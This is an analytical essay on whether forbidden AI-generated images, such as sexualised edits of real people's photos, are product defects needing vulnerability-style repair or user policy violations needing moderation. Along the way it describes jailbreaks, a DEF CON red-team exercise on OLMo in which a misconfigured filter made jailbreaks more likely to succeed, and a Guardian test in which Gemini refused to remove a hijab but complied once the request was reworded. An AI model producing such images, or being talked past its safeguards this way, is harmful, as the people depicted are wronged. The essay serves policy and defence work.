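# Misuse of image generators: handling it as a product defect or as a policy violation

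## How a forbidden image is made, and the two ways to respond

An image generator is a program that makes or alters pictures in response to a written request. Many generators accept a photograph, so a user can ask to change the background, the season or someone's clothes. The companies that run them forbid some kinds of pictures, but people still obtain them. Forbidden pictures include sexualised pictures of real people, faked election scenes and edits that make a news photograph show something false.

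Forbidden sexual images have the longest record. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces them from December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of fake nudes of famous women with a face-swapping model, to December 2025, when X users had the chatbot Grok produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied 24,105 AI-made explicit items posted over 41 days on one 4chan board and found that most targets were not celebrities.

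A company can respond to such a picture in two ways. In content moderation, it treats the picture as a user's breach of its rules, takes it down and perhaps penalises the account. In vulnerability response, it treats the picture as evidence that its own system failed, then reproduces the failure and repairs it, much as software firms handle security holes.

### One case, from photograph to complaint

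Suppose an office worker opens a commercial image editor, uploads a colleague's portrait from the firm's staff page and asks for a version showing her in her underwear. The editor returns one within a minute. He posts it on a social network under her name. A friend sends her the link the next morning, and she complains to the network.

The case is invented, but its elements are common. Ding and colleagues describe apps that "undress" a person from a yearbook photo or a social media post in minutes. They also cite WIRED's reporting that people had used general-purpose products, ChatGPT and Gemini, to strip women in photos down to bikinis.

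Someone could have acted at six points:

1. Request. The editor receives a photograph of a real person together with words asking for a sexual edit. A check on the input could refuse the pair.
2. Generation. The model itself could decline, or lack the ability, if its makers had trained it that way.
3. Output check. A classifier, meaning a model that judges whether an image breaks a rule, could inspect the finished picture before the user sees it.
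4. Mark. The editor could attach information on the picture's origin, either as signed metadata under the C2PA standard or as an invisible watermark such as Google DeepMind's SynthID. A mark stops nothing by itself, but it helps others recognise the picture later.
5. Publication. The social network could examine the upload, read the mark if one survives, and block or label the post.
6. Complaint. The network could remove the picture once the colleague reports it.

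The company behind the editor controls the first four points. It is the provider, meaning the company that runs or releases the image generator. The social network is the platform, the service on which the image appears and spreads. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, similarly defines an online platform as a hosting service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request.

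The provider had the portrait, the wording of the request and the resulting image. The platform has only the image, and its moderators may not be able to tell which editor made it. Unless somebody forwards the complaint, the provider never learns of it, and the editor will keep accepting the same request.

Sometimes one group of companies runs both the image generator and the platform that publishes its images. Grok posted its images straight into the comment threads of X, so generation and publication happened almost in one step. Companies that do neither can also have influence. Ding and colleagues map eleven categories of technology, including search engines, payment processors and app stores. They cite an NBC News report that Apple threatened to drop Grok from its App Store over the images.

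### A hosted service and an open-weight model

The office worker used a hosted service, so the model ran on the provider's computers and every request passed through them. The provider can therefore change the checks for all users at once. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, points out that the operator of a cloud service can fix a problem in place because the same company writes and installs the repair.

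An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. If the office worker had used one on a home computer, he would have controlled all of the first four points himself and could have switched off any checks that came with the files. The developer can improve the next release but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing models, banned models depicting real people. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face, according to Ding and colleagues.

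*From Celebrities to Anyone* found that open-source models with weak safeguards dominated production on the 4chan board, so even a perfect repair of every hosted editor would leave a good part of the supply untouched. A board where people trade such images on request probably attracts users with more technical skill than the average office worker, so the finding is weak evidence of which tool an office worker would use. Reporting the problem also wouldn't help with apps built to undress people, because their operators already know what the apps do.

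### What to call the failure

Four terms compete in the research literature. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting form, define them as follows:

- A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate a policy, explicit or implicit, on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system.
- An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations.
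- A hazard is "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", in the usage of safety engineers.
- A vulnerability has the same definition, word for word, but it is the term security professionals use for threats to software.

"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms because it requires neither bad intent nor past harm. In the colleague's case, the incident is the posted picture, and the flaw is that the editor would make such a picture. That flaw was a hazard before anyone exploited it.

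Whether it is also a vulnerability depends on the definition. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) quote the stricter definition used by CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, under which a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The office worker stole no data from the provider and disabled nothing, so by that definition he found no vulnerability. Because the definition excludes such cases, Cattell and colleagues argued for "flaw" as a separate term, meaning unexpected model behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of the design.

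"Defect" is the better word for this question, and here it means only a repeatable condition in a provider's system that lets it produce what the provider's own rules or the law forbid, not a one-off mistake or a merely disappointing picture. The word places the failure in the product without implying that anyone broke in. Security agencies already use it in passing; CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, uses the term "security defects". A policy violation, the opposite label, is an act by a user that breaks the rules of a provider or platform. The office worker's request can be a policy violation while the editor's compliance is a defect.

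### Vulnerability response, step by step

Suppose someone else, perhaps a researcher who has heard of the case, suspects that the editor would do the same to any portrait. The steps below follow CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* and CISA's guidance, both written for ordinary software.

The researcher first reports the problem privately to the provider, so that others can't use the description to make similar images while the editor still complies with such requests. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, app or another company's product) and, because local law varies, the user's location.

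The supplier then acknowledges the report. CISA suggests doing this within a set period, such as two to three business days. It also advises suppliers to keep the reporting channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report, underestimate its importance or disclose it by accident.

The provider then tries to reproduce the result. With conventional software, the same input usually triggers the same fault, but an image model may refuse a request four times and comply on the fifth, so the provider has to find out how often it fails. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is worth little, but a report of an easy way past the filter is valuable. They add that some outcomes are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

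If the failure is real, staff rate its severity and decide how soon to deal with it. A sensible rating for an image editor would reflect how serious the harm is and how little skill the request takes. In the colleague's case, the harm is serious and one plain sentence was enough to produce the image.

The next step is repair, which may mean adding an input or output check or, as Cattell and colleagues note of machine learning generally, retraining the model or redefining its purpose. CISA also tells development teams to look for other examples of the same class of fault, because a fix may close only one route to the model, as happened with Grok. On 9 January 2026 X restricted the chatbot's image function to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the model through the Grok website and app.

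The retest checks whether the repair holds. In CERT/CC's scheme, the reporter confirms the fix. This is harder for outsiders with a hosted model, because the provider can change it without showing a new version number. Once the behaviour has changed, outsiders can't demonstrate what it used to be, so good records from before the repair matter.

The last step is public disclosure, on a timetable that the parties agree on. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after its first attempt to contact the company, but it will negotiate, and it may publish sooner if it sees significant evidence that people are already exploiting the problem. It concedes that 45 days is "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation. Long delays are also risky because, as CISA warns, someone malicious may find the same fault independently. Public disclosure is less common for hosted services, and a provider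 may fix the editor without anyone outside learning of the fault.

If the forbidden image shows a child, the case must stay out of this procedure, because possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be a crime. The *FLARE-AI* form starts with a question about this and directs anyone who answers yes to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

### Content moderation, step by step

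The colleague herself wants the picture removed, which is what moderation is designed to do. The Digital Services Act sets out the stages of moderation in some detail for services in the EU.

She begins with a complaint, which the Act calls a notice. Any individual or entity may submit one. The platform's form must let the sender explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location, provide a name and email address, and include a statement of good faith. The platform must confirm receipt without undue delay.

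A moderator, a program or both then compare the picture with a rule, which may be a statute but is usually the platform's own. According to a European Commission figure reported by Isalia Stieffatre for the news service Agence Europe, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions. Most decisions also start without a complaint. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million records of moderation decisions by eight large platforms in the second half of 2025. Most of these platforms took the vast majority of their actions on their own initiative.

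If the picture breaks the rule, the platform can remove it, label it or reduce its visibility, and must give the person who posted it a statement of reasons. It may also penalise the account. The Act requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, so a single post like the office worker's would not require suspension, though the platform's own rules may be stricter. The provider can also moderate by closing the account that requested the picture.

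The colleague can appeal a refusal to remove the picture, and the office worker can appeal its removal. Both have at least six months to do so, and the platform may not decide the appeal by automation alone. After that, they can go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to issue a non-binding decision. Appeals are worth making. By Stieffatre's account, such bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions. People presumably bring the doubtful cases, so the 52% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

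### The two processes side by side

| | Vulnerability response | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The condition in the provider's system that lets the image through | A single image, or the account behind it |
| Who may report | Anyone, on CISA's advice, though each provider sets its own scope | Any individual or entity, under the EU Act |
| Success | The same request and its close variants fail on retest | The image has gone or carries a label, and the decision stands on appeal |
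| Usual time | First reply in two to three business days; publication about 45 days after first contact | 48 hours for reported intimate images in the US; "timely" in the EU, with no fixed number |

These times are targets and legal limits, and actual performance is harder to establish. The 48-hour limit comes from the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal duty took effect in May 2026. In the EU, platforms must publish the median time they take to act on notices, but the underlying records are uneven. X labelled almost all of its 218,000 entries in the EU database as synthetic media, and recorded nearly all of them as handled without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

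The two processes can run at once, and the colleague's case needs both, one to remove the post and the other to repair the editor. Hardly anyone would make her wait 45 days for a takedown, so the dispute is about which failures call for a report to the provider, a severity rating and a repair that somebody checks, in addition to removal of the image.

Her case is a strong candidate for treatment as a product defect because a simple request produced a clearly forbidden image. It would be weaker if a user had tried forty phrasings to get one borderline picture. Legal definitions do not settle the matter. The EU Act defines content moderation as action against material "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users, but here the office worker provided a portrait and a sentence, and the provider's model generated the image.

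## Arguments for and against calling it a defect

A provider that treats the colleague's picture only as a policy violation can close the office worker's account and consider the matter finished. Calling it a defect as well means that someone has to find out why the image editor produced the picture and prevent it from happening again. Google and OpenAI both invite people to report failures of this kind, but have excluded most of them from the programmes that handle security faults. They seem to have had chatbots in mind when they gave their reasons, some of which are weak when the output is a picture of a real person.

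### What a repair adds to a removal

Removing the image takes down only one copy. The office worker can post another elsewhere, and everyone else who uses the editor can still make similar images. Closing his account stops him only until he opens a new one, and it doesn't fix the editor. A repaired editor blocks the request for every user, before there is an image to share.

A defect process also assigns the failure an owner, records it and sets a deadline. Under its policy for the CVE catalogue, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days and to work out a disclosure timetable with the reporter after the fix. But the policy excludes model "behavior or content", so a report about the colleague's picture would have to go elsewhere. OpenAI also generally reserves no CVE number for faults on its own servers, which makes the public record less useful for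 a hosted editor.

A defect report can be useful to several companies at once, since a prompt that gets one image editor to undress the person in a portrait may well work in a competitor's. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many AI systems, but companies that receive reports do not pass them on by default, so whoever finds a flaw must write to each company separately. Their proposed form would send one standard report to several developers.

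### Why two proposals extend "flaw" beyond security

Cattell et al. measure flaws against the provider's stated intent, so they want every provider to publish an extended model card, a document that sets out the purpose of the whole system and its known limits. In one of their sample statements, the provider of an image generator promises pictures that are safe for work, safe for children and free of demographic bias. A provider that had published this would have to accept the colleague's picture as a flaw, even though nobody broke into the system.

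The card covers the whole system because safeguards are often outside the model. For instance, a language model may be able to produce hate speech, while its provider runs a detector alongside it and states that the two together block hate speech. Any hate speech that gets through is then reportable. The same applies to an image editor whose provider advertises a check on finished pictures.

Under the proposal, a reporter submits samples and argues that they violate the card. The provider checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the problem is in scope and contradicts the stated purpose. If the provider rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues want the panel because the provider is sometimes the only party able to verify a fault, and they don't think it should also make the final decision. The panel could examine confidential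 data that the provider would not show to the reporter. Once the provider accepts a report, it would keep the samples and rerun them periodically, since a fault repaired in one version can return in the next.

They also deal with uses the maker never planned. The provider would add such a use to the card once it passed a threshold, fixed in advance, for how common it is. A company that designed an outfit editor for people's own selfies could then no longer dismiss reports about photographs of other people if a good share of its users were uploading them.

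A weakness of this approach is that it cannot hold a company to promises the company never made. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the French developer Mistral published a sparse model card for a base model, meant for others to build on, and that this purpose rules out many possible reports. A less scrupulous provider could rule out reports in the same way by promising little.

Longpre and colleagues use a definition that narrows this gap because it also counts breaches of implicit policies. They credit it partly to Cattell and colleagues and partly to an earlier paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They also cite that paper's observation that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable, a problem their common form is meant to solve. The form accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, which are sorted afterwards. The definition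 is vague, however, because almost any complaint can be based on an implicit policy. A provider's published rules and the law give a firmer test for images, and the law applies whatever the provider has promised.

Organisers tested Cattell and colleagues' scheme at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports over two days. The reviewing panel paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. It sent back most submissions at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure without evidence of a systematic one.

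The panel then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. So many people submitted jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, that the panel had stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day. One security engineer, frustrated by the early rejections, learned to assemble systematic evidence and left with $2,350. Outsiders can evidently learn the standard, though these participants had reviewers in the room to coach them. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, which would be expensive for a provider with millions of users.

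### "It only affects the user's own session"

Google (2023) published its criteria for AI bug reports on 26 October 2023. The criteria exclude using a product to generate "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own ...", and Google directs such reports to a separate channel. The reasoning comes from security, where a person who disrupts only their own session has not attacked anyone. It works well enough when a user gets a chatbot to write a rude poem that only the user reads.

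It works poorly for the colleague, who was never in the session and may not have a Google account. Under the same criteria, Google accepts some kinds of model manipulation only if they change "a victim's account or data", so the criteria don't obviously cover a victim who is not a customer.

A provider could answer that the injury happens at publication, which is a separate act on someone else's service. This fairly describes a fake election scene, which misleads nobody while it stays on its maker's computer. The argument is less convincing for a sexual picture of a real woman, because many people would say the office worker had wronged her before he posted it. Even if they are mistaken, the image editor supplied the one thing he needed, a picture he could not easily have made himself.

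### "There is no discrete bug to fix"

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, on 11 April 2023. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the rules excluded model safety issues on the ground that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI said such issues often need substantial research and a broader approach, and asked people to report them on a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, quotes a similar statement from Google that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

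One argument against calling misuse a defect is that the ability behind it also has legitimate uses and is hard to remove. No line of code in an image model makes it undress people. The model learned to draw skin and change clothes by training on a very large number of pictures, and the same ability is used for swimwear catalogues and figure drawing. Retraining might take months and damage those uses, while users can get around a block on one phrase by rewording it.

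Still, a provider can often repair the system around the model. While processing reports, the DEF CON panel discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter in an unexpectedly permissive way. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of issuing a guaranteed refusal. McGregor and colleagues write that this made jailbreaks more likely to succeed. One setting therefore contributed to many reports that could have looked like unrelated content failures. OLMo produces text, but an image editor with separate input and output checks could have the same kind of fault.

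An incomplete repair can also be worth making. Suppose an image editor complies with a forbidden request with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent. Someone who tries n times gets at least one picture with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the first picture takes 1/p attempts on average.

| Chance of compliance per attempt | Chance of at least one picture in five attempts | Average attempts needed |
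|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 2 |
| 10% | 41% | 10 |
| 1% | 5% | 100 |

Going from the first row to the last would probably stop most casual users, including the office worker, who had his picture within a minute. But a million forbidden requests at a 1% success rate would still yield about 10,000 pictures. Users also learn from refusals and rephrase, so the independence assumption overstates how well the repair would work.

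Some companies exclude content failures because they cannot reproduce them consistently; Piao and colleagues cite Meta as an example. Companies can instead set a threshold for how often a failure must occur. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, accepts a report that outside text can hijack a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). That threshold would be far too lenient for sexual edits of real people, since an image editor that complied with one request in ten would pass.

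In the same programme, OpenAI partly changed its 2023 position. It still excludes jailbreaks but will consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It thereby accepts that some safety failures have discrete fixes. The condition is still a problem for the colleague, because "user harm", read literally, does not include harm to her.

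### "Abuse risks are often inherent to product features"

Piao and colleagues took their title from this remark of Google's and treat it as a typical reason for leaving content failures out of scope. Google made the remark when introducing a programme that pays for abuse reports, with rewards of up to $13,337 under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* as of March 2025. Google argued that it often should not switch off a feature just because people can misuse it, and that the feature needs protections against misuse at scale.

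The rules illustrate this with Google Maps. A technique for flooding a listing with fake reviews undetected would qualify, but a report that one business has fake ratings would not. The picture of the colleague resembles the report about one business. A demonstration that the editor will undress the person in any portrait resembles the technique, and the missing protection is a check on requests for sexual edits of real people. On this reading, the remark supports calling the missing check a defect, but not the clothes-editing feature itself. Google has not extended the reasoning that far, because the same rules exclude content made in the user's own session.

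They also exclude harmful uses of an AI product that are already possible with other tools. Undressing apps and unfiltered open-weight models exist, so a provider could apply this exclusion to nearly every forbidden picture. But the office worker did not have to find such an app or install a model. A mainstream editor lets people who would never have looked for a specialist tool make the same picture with one plain sentence.

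In a comparison that favours the companies, Piao and colleagues say that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling of abusive messages. On this view, AI has mainly raised expectations about preventing harm. The comparison fits image editors only loosely, because a spell-checker corrects abuse the user has already written, whereas the image editor drew the underwear and the body.

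### Rewards, delays and floods of reports

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate reward programme for Google's AI products on 6 October 2025. The programme excludes jailbreaks. Google explained that it did not consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues" (quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). It said the programme was meant to give timely and valuable rewards for reports of security and abuse problems. Google asked people to keep reporting jailbreaks through the feedback function inside each product (quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

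Providers have a reason not to pay bounties for reports of content failures. A programme that pays promptly needs a quick verdict on each report, while a content failure may become clear only as a pattern across many reports, and work on it may last for months. But a provider can still assign the failure to someone, rank it, repair it and test the repair. The dispute over images would be easier to follow if both sides separated whether to pay a bounty from whether to make a repair.

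Open reporting channels can, however, attract too many reports, as Google has found with ordinary software. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how the company temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. In March, Google had already complained about reports of bugs that AI tools had hallucinated. A channel for image failures could fill up even faster, because every successful attempt produces a new image to report.

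Providers could require evidence of a repeatable failure, as the DEF CON panel eventually did. McGregor and colleagues also recommend filtering submissions by the sender's past record, as the bounty company Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. That would help with mass submissions, but it would count against the colleague, who has never filed a report before. Complaints from people who appear in the pictures would need a separate route, and staff there could pass the technical part to the engineers.

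### The objection from context

The same image can be acceptable in one setting and abusive in another. A woman might upload her own portrait and ask to see herself in a bikini, and a stranger might make the same request with her photo. A cartoonist might show a prime minister in prison clothes to make a political point, while another user might make the same picture hoping people will take it for news. A newspaper might reproduce a fake to expose it. Engineers who see only a request and a picture cannot tell who consented, who is joking or what the public needs to see.

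The DEF CON panel ran into this problem with text. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on what the user intended to do with it, and refusing could be a mistake if the purpose was benign. Some outputs were taboo or illegal in one culture but legal or even celebrated in another. McGregor and colleagues mention depictions of religious figures, an example that applies at least as much to pictures.

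Cattell and colleagues concede that reports on ethical questions are hard to judge, particularly when they involve political speech. Their example is Facebook's rules on hate speech and harassment. These rules are so intricate that an outsider can submit a report that looks damning but reveals no flaw, and the company can dismiss a sound report with statistics that outsiders cannot check. Cattell and colleagues' independent panel would help with the second problem, but it would still have to decide whether a picture was satire, which a background in software security does not prepare anyone to do.

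Mistakes also affect more people when misuse is handled as a defect. A moderator who wrongly removes a cartoon takes down one image, and its author can appeal. But if an engineer responds to a defect report with an overly broad filter, that filter will block every similar cartoon from then on, and most of the people affected will have no finished image on which to base an appeal.

One reply is that engineers only have to decide whether a picture breaks an existing rule, not judge speech from scratch. The provider weighed satire and consent, or should have, when it wrote the rule. This works for rules that staff can apply by looking only at the request, the uploaded photograph and the result. The ban on sexual images of children is one such rule, because it applies whatever the context. A provider can adopt a similarly firm rule for adults by refusing all sexual edits of uploaded photographs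 of real people. That rule would deny a harmless picture to the woman who wanted to see herself in a bikini, but the provider would never have to guess whether the person in a photograph consented.

That trade-off seems reasonable for sexual edits, but it would be a poor one for pictures of politicians, because banning every invented scene with a head of government would eliminate much satire to stop a few deceptions. The objection is therefore strong against treating political pictures as defects merely because somebody finds them misleading, but weak against treating the colleague's picture as one.

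### Tracking failures without paying for reports

Piao and colleagues take a middle position. Content problems account for 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, but they do not argue that companies should cover these problems in their bounties. They recommend that companies at least track the trends through dedicated safety reporting and by monitoring use. They consider OpenAI's public reports on malicious use a step in the right direction, and want companies to share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm and help decide where to set the threshold.

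Collecting unpaid reports and counting failures by version suits a model that fails only some of the time, because the failure rate can't be determined from a single report. Without payments, people also have less reason to submit reports in bulk. Google and OpenAI already do part of this, since both collect content reports outside their bounty programs. According to SecurityWeek, Google wants these reports to include the model, the context and other metadata, which an analyst would need to count failures by version.

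A provider that counts failures can still leave them unfixed. An average can also hide a rare but serious fault. If the editor handles a hundred million edits a month and produces fake nudes of two hundred people, the failure rate is 0.0002%, which would look excellent on a chart. Tracking would help the colleague more if certain failures, or a rise past a fixed threshold, required the provider to open a defect with a named owner.

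### What each position predicts

Evidence could settle part of the dispute, because the positions imply different outcomes. If forbidden pictures result from defects in the ordinary sense, investigators should be able to trace many of them to a few causes, such as a missing check or a wrong setting. After a repair, the original request and its paraphrases should fail when sent from new accounts, and complaints about the repaired editor should fall relative to those about its rivals. Old failures should return more often at providers that do not rerun old samples on new versions. The OLMo filter is one case that supports the defect view, though it comes from a text model at a two-day event.

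If OpenAI was right in 2023, users should be able to get around each repair within days by rewording their prompts, and failure rates should fall mainly when a company releases a new model, whether or not anyone sent in reports. A provider could check this in its own logs by comparing failure rates in the weeks after each repair with those in the weeks after each release.

Whether to rely on account bans depends on how many people make the forbidden pictures. If a small group makes most of them, closing those accounts should reduce the number sharply. If thousands of people make one or two each, as the office worker did, bans will always come too late and only a change to the editor will help. Providers know how many such pictures each account makes and could publish the figures without naming anybody.

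To test the objection from context, several reviewers could independently judge the same requests and pictures against the provider's rules, with no other information. If the objection is right, they should often disagree. If they nearly always agree about sexual edits of real people but often disagree about pictures of politicians, the two kinds of picture need different treatment. Researchers could also count how many legitimate requests an image editor refuses before and after a repair, to find out how much satire and consensual use the repair blocks.

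Tracking failure rates without rewards should work if publicity and internal pressure are enough to make companies act on the results. In that case, the rates should fall at companies that publish them, even where nobody has a duty to repair a particular fault. If the published rates stay level for several years, tracking alone is not enough.

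## How to sort a likeness, an election image and a deceptive edit

Whoever receives a complaint about an AI-made picture must decide whether to send it to moderators, the provider's engineers, both, or the people who write the provider's rules. They often have to do this before anyone has agreed on what counts as a defect. The six questions below help with that decision. The sequence is a synthesis that no provider publishes as a whole, so each entry notes any published basis it has.

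### The six questions

1. Is the picture harming someone now? If so, ask for its removal at once and work through the other questions in the meantime. Companies' own forms support putting this first. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), for example, describes a removal form for sexual pictures of real people that works without an account and is separate from any bug programme.

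2. Can anyone trace the picture to a particular hosted system? If it came from an open-weight model or an unknown tool, moderation is usually the only route left. Google publishes a criterion of this kind. On its complaint form for people whose likeness someone has used, Google runs an automated check and stops the submission if it finds that Google's AI did not make the picture.

3. Does the provider forbid the picture whatever the context? If it does, continue. If the rule depends on the user's purpose and the request did not reveal that purpose, the case belongs with moderators, because no check could have told the abusive request from a harmless one. If neither a rule nor the law forbids the picture, the complaint is a challenge to the provider's policy. Providers publish their rules, but the "whatever the context" test is an addition. In *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications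 for AI Systems*, Microsoft instead weighs context case by case, including the depth of the model's response and how available the information already is.

4. Did a safeguard fail, or was there none? This question has no published basis. It decides what the report should ask for, which is either the repair of an existing check or the creation of a new one. A refusal followed by compliance with a reworded request suggests a failed check. Both situations are defects if the provider forbids the picture.

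5. Can someone repeat the result? If not, moderators deal with the copy and the provider keeps a record. OpenAI's 50% threshold is a published criterion, but it covers only hijacked agents, so anyone reporting a picture has to argue for a suitable rate.

6. Would some change stop it? This follows OpenAI's condition that a flaw have discrete remediation steps. The reporter doesn't have to design the repair, only to name a plausible one that would spare most legitimate uses. If there is none, the dispute is about whether the provider should offer the feature at all, or keep a rule it cannot enforce.

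| Route | Answers that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Moderation only | The picture is doing harm, but nobody can trace or repeat it, or only the user's purpose makes it a violation |
| Defect report only | No harm yet; the picture is traceable, forbidden, repeatable and preventable |
| Both | The same, with the picture already in circulation |
| Challenge to the provider's policy | No rule or law forbids the picture, or no acceptable change would stop it |

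Someone can challenge the provider's policy and ask the platform showing the picture to remove it at the same time, since the platform may have stricter rules than the provider whose generator made it.

### What five providers forbid

The third question depends on the exact wording of the policies. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* and Microsoft's content policy for Image Creator. It also includes the acceptable use policy (2026) of Grok's maker, xAI, which now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI.

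| Provider and date | Real people | Public figures | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 | No "non-consensual intimate content"; no likeness used "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity" | No separate rule | No "foreign or domestic election interference" |
| Google, last modified 17 December 2024 | No "non-consensual intimate imagery"; no undisclosed impersonation "in order to deceive" | No separate rule | No "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes", again "in order to deceive" |
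| SpaceXSI, effective 14 August 2026 | No "undressing or nudifying real persons"; no "portraying them in a false light" | No separate rule | No rule |
| Midjourney, undated, as of June 2026 | No imagery "that could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm" | No "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" | No images "to try to influence the outcome of an election" |
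| Microsoft, undated, as of March 2026 | No "degrading or demeaning images" that target individuals | No separate rule | No content "intentionally deceptive and likely to adversely affect the public interest", including on election integrity |

Google's and Microsoft's rules on deception depend on what the user intends, which is rarely clear from the finished picture. Google also allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. OpenAI's rule on likeness depends on consent and on whether people could mistake the picture for a real one. Midjourney's rule on public figures depends only on a judgement that the picture is offensive or inflammatory.

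OpenAI has been stricter about edits than its general rules suggest. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (22 July 2025) forbids editing a picture of any real individual "without their explicit consent". It is less strict about depicting public figures from a text prompt, which it acknowledges the generator can often do, and it offers those figures a form to opt out.

Because of these differences, producing the same image can be a defect at one company and intended behaviour at another. Midjourney tells its users to avoid nudity altogether, while SpaceXSI's sexual rules cover real people and children but not invented adults. If both companies' generators produced a nude picture of an invented adult on request, Midjourney would need to fix its generator but SpaceXSI would not.

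### A sexualised edit of a private person's photograph

The office worker's picture of his colleague in her underwear harms her for as long as it stays up, so the removal request goes to the social network first.

Tracing the picture is harder, because she does not know which editor he used. If she suspects Google's, she can try the likeness form, provided she is an adult with a personal Google account and completes a selfie check. But even a successful complaint would be handled as moderation. The action Google mentions is blocking or restricting the account of the user who made the picture, so someone would still have to report the editor's behaviour separately.

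All five providers have a rule that covers the picture. SpaceXSI's rule on undressing is the strictest because it does not mention consent, and Midjourney promises "especially strict action" against anyone attempting sexualised images of real people. OpenAI's and Google's relevant rules depend on consent, which an image editor cannot detect. But nothing in the request, which consisted of a staff portrait and one sentence, suggested that she had agreed, and OpenAI's 2025 guidance required the user to have her explicit consent for any edit. Answering yes to the third question is therefore reasonable.

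Whether a safeguard failed depends on the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes four safeguards: a check on the request before it reaches the image model, a check on the input text and pictures, an analysis of the text and pictures together for malicious edits, and a check on the finished picture. On ChatGPT, the colleague's picture would have had to get past all four.

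According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), xAI announced in mid-January that it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. A bikini edit from the first days of January therefore suggests that a check was missing, while the same edit in February suggests that a check failed. The announcement also suggests that xAI thought a change to the product could stop such pictures.

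Someone still has to reproduce the result. OpenAI now lists "unsolicited safety testing" among forbidden uses, so an outsider may do better to send the company the original request and let its staff run it. If the image editor produces the same result, the case needs to be handled as both a product defect and a policy violation.

The office worker did wrong by choosing a colleague, requesting the picture and posting it under her name. The image editor's narrower fault was accepting a photograph of a real woman together with a request for a sexual edit.

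A less obvious likeness case arose in autumn 2026, when Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted a picture of a Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and bare her arms. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that the Guardian could not tell which software he had used, if any. There is no known provider to contact, so the picture is a matter for X's moderators.

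The Guardian then tried a similar edit on an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok removed her hijab. Gemini refused, citing consent, but removed the hijab when asked to make her look more "western". Gemini's safeguard failed because rewording the request was enough to get around it. For Grok, a reviewer would first need to establish whether SpaceXSI's ban on "undressing" covers headscarves. If it doesn't, the complaint is about the policy. A provider could also reply that the edit broke no rule protecting real people because the woman did not exist, although its system may be unable to tell an AI-generated person from a real one.

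### A candidate under arrest
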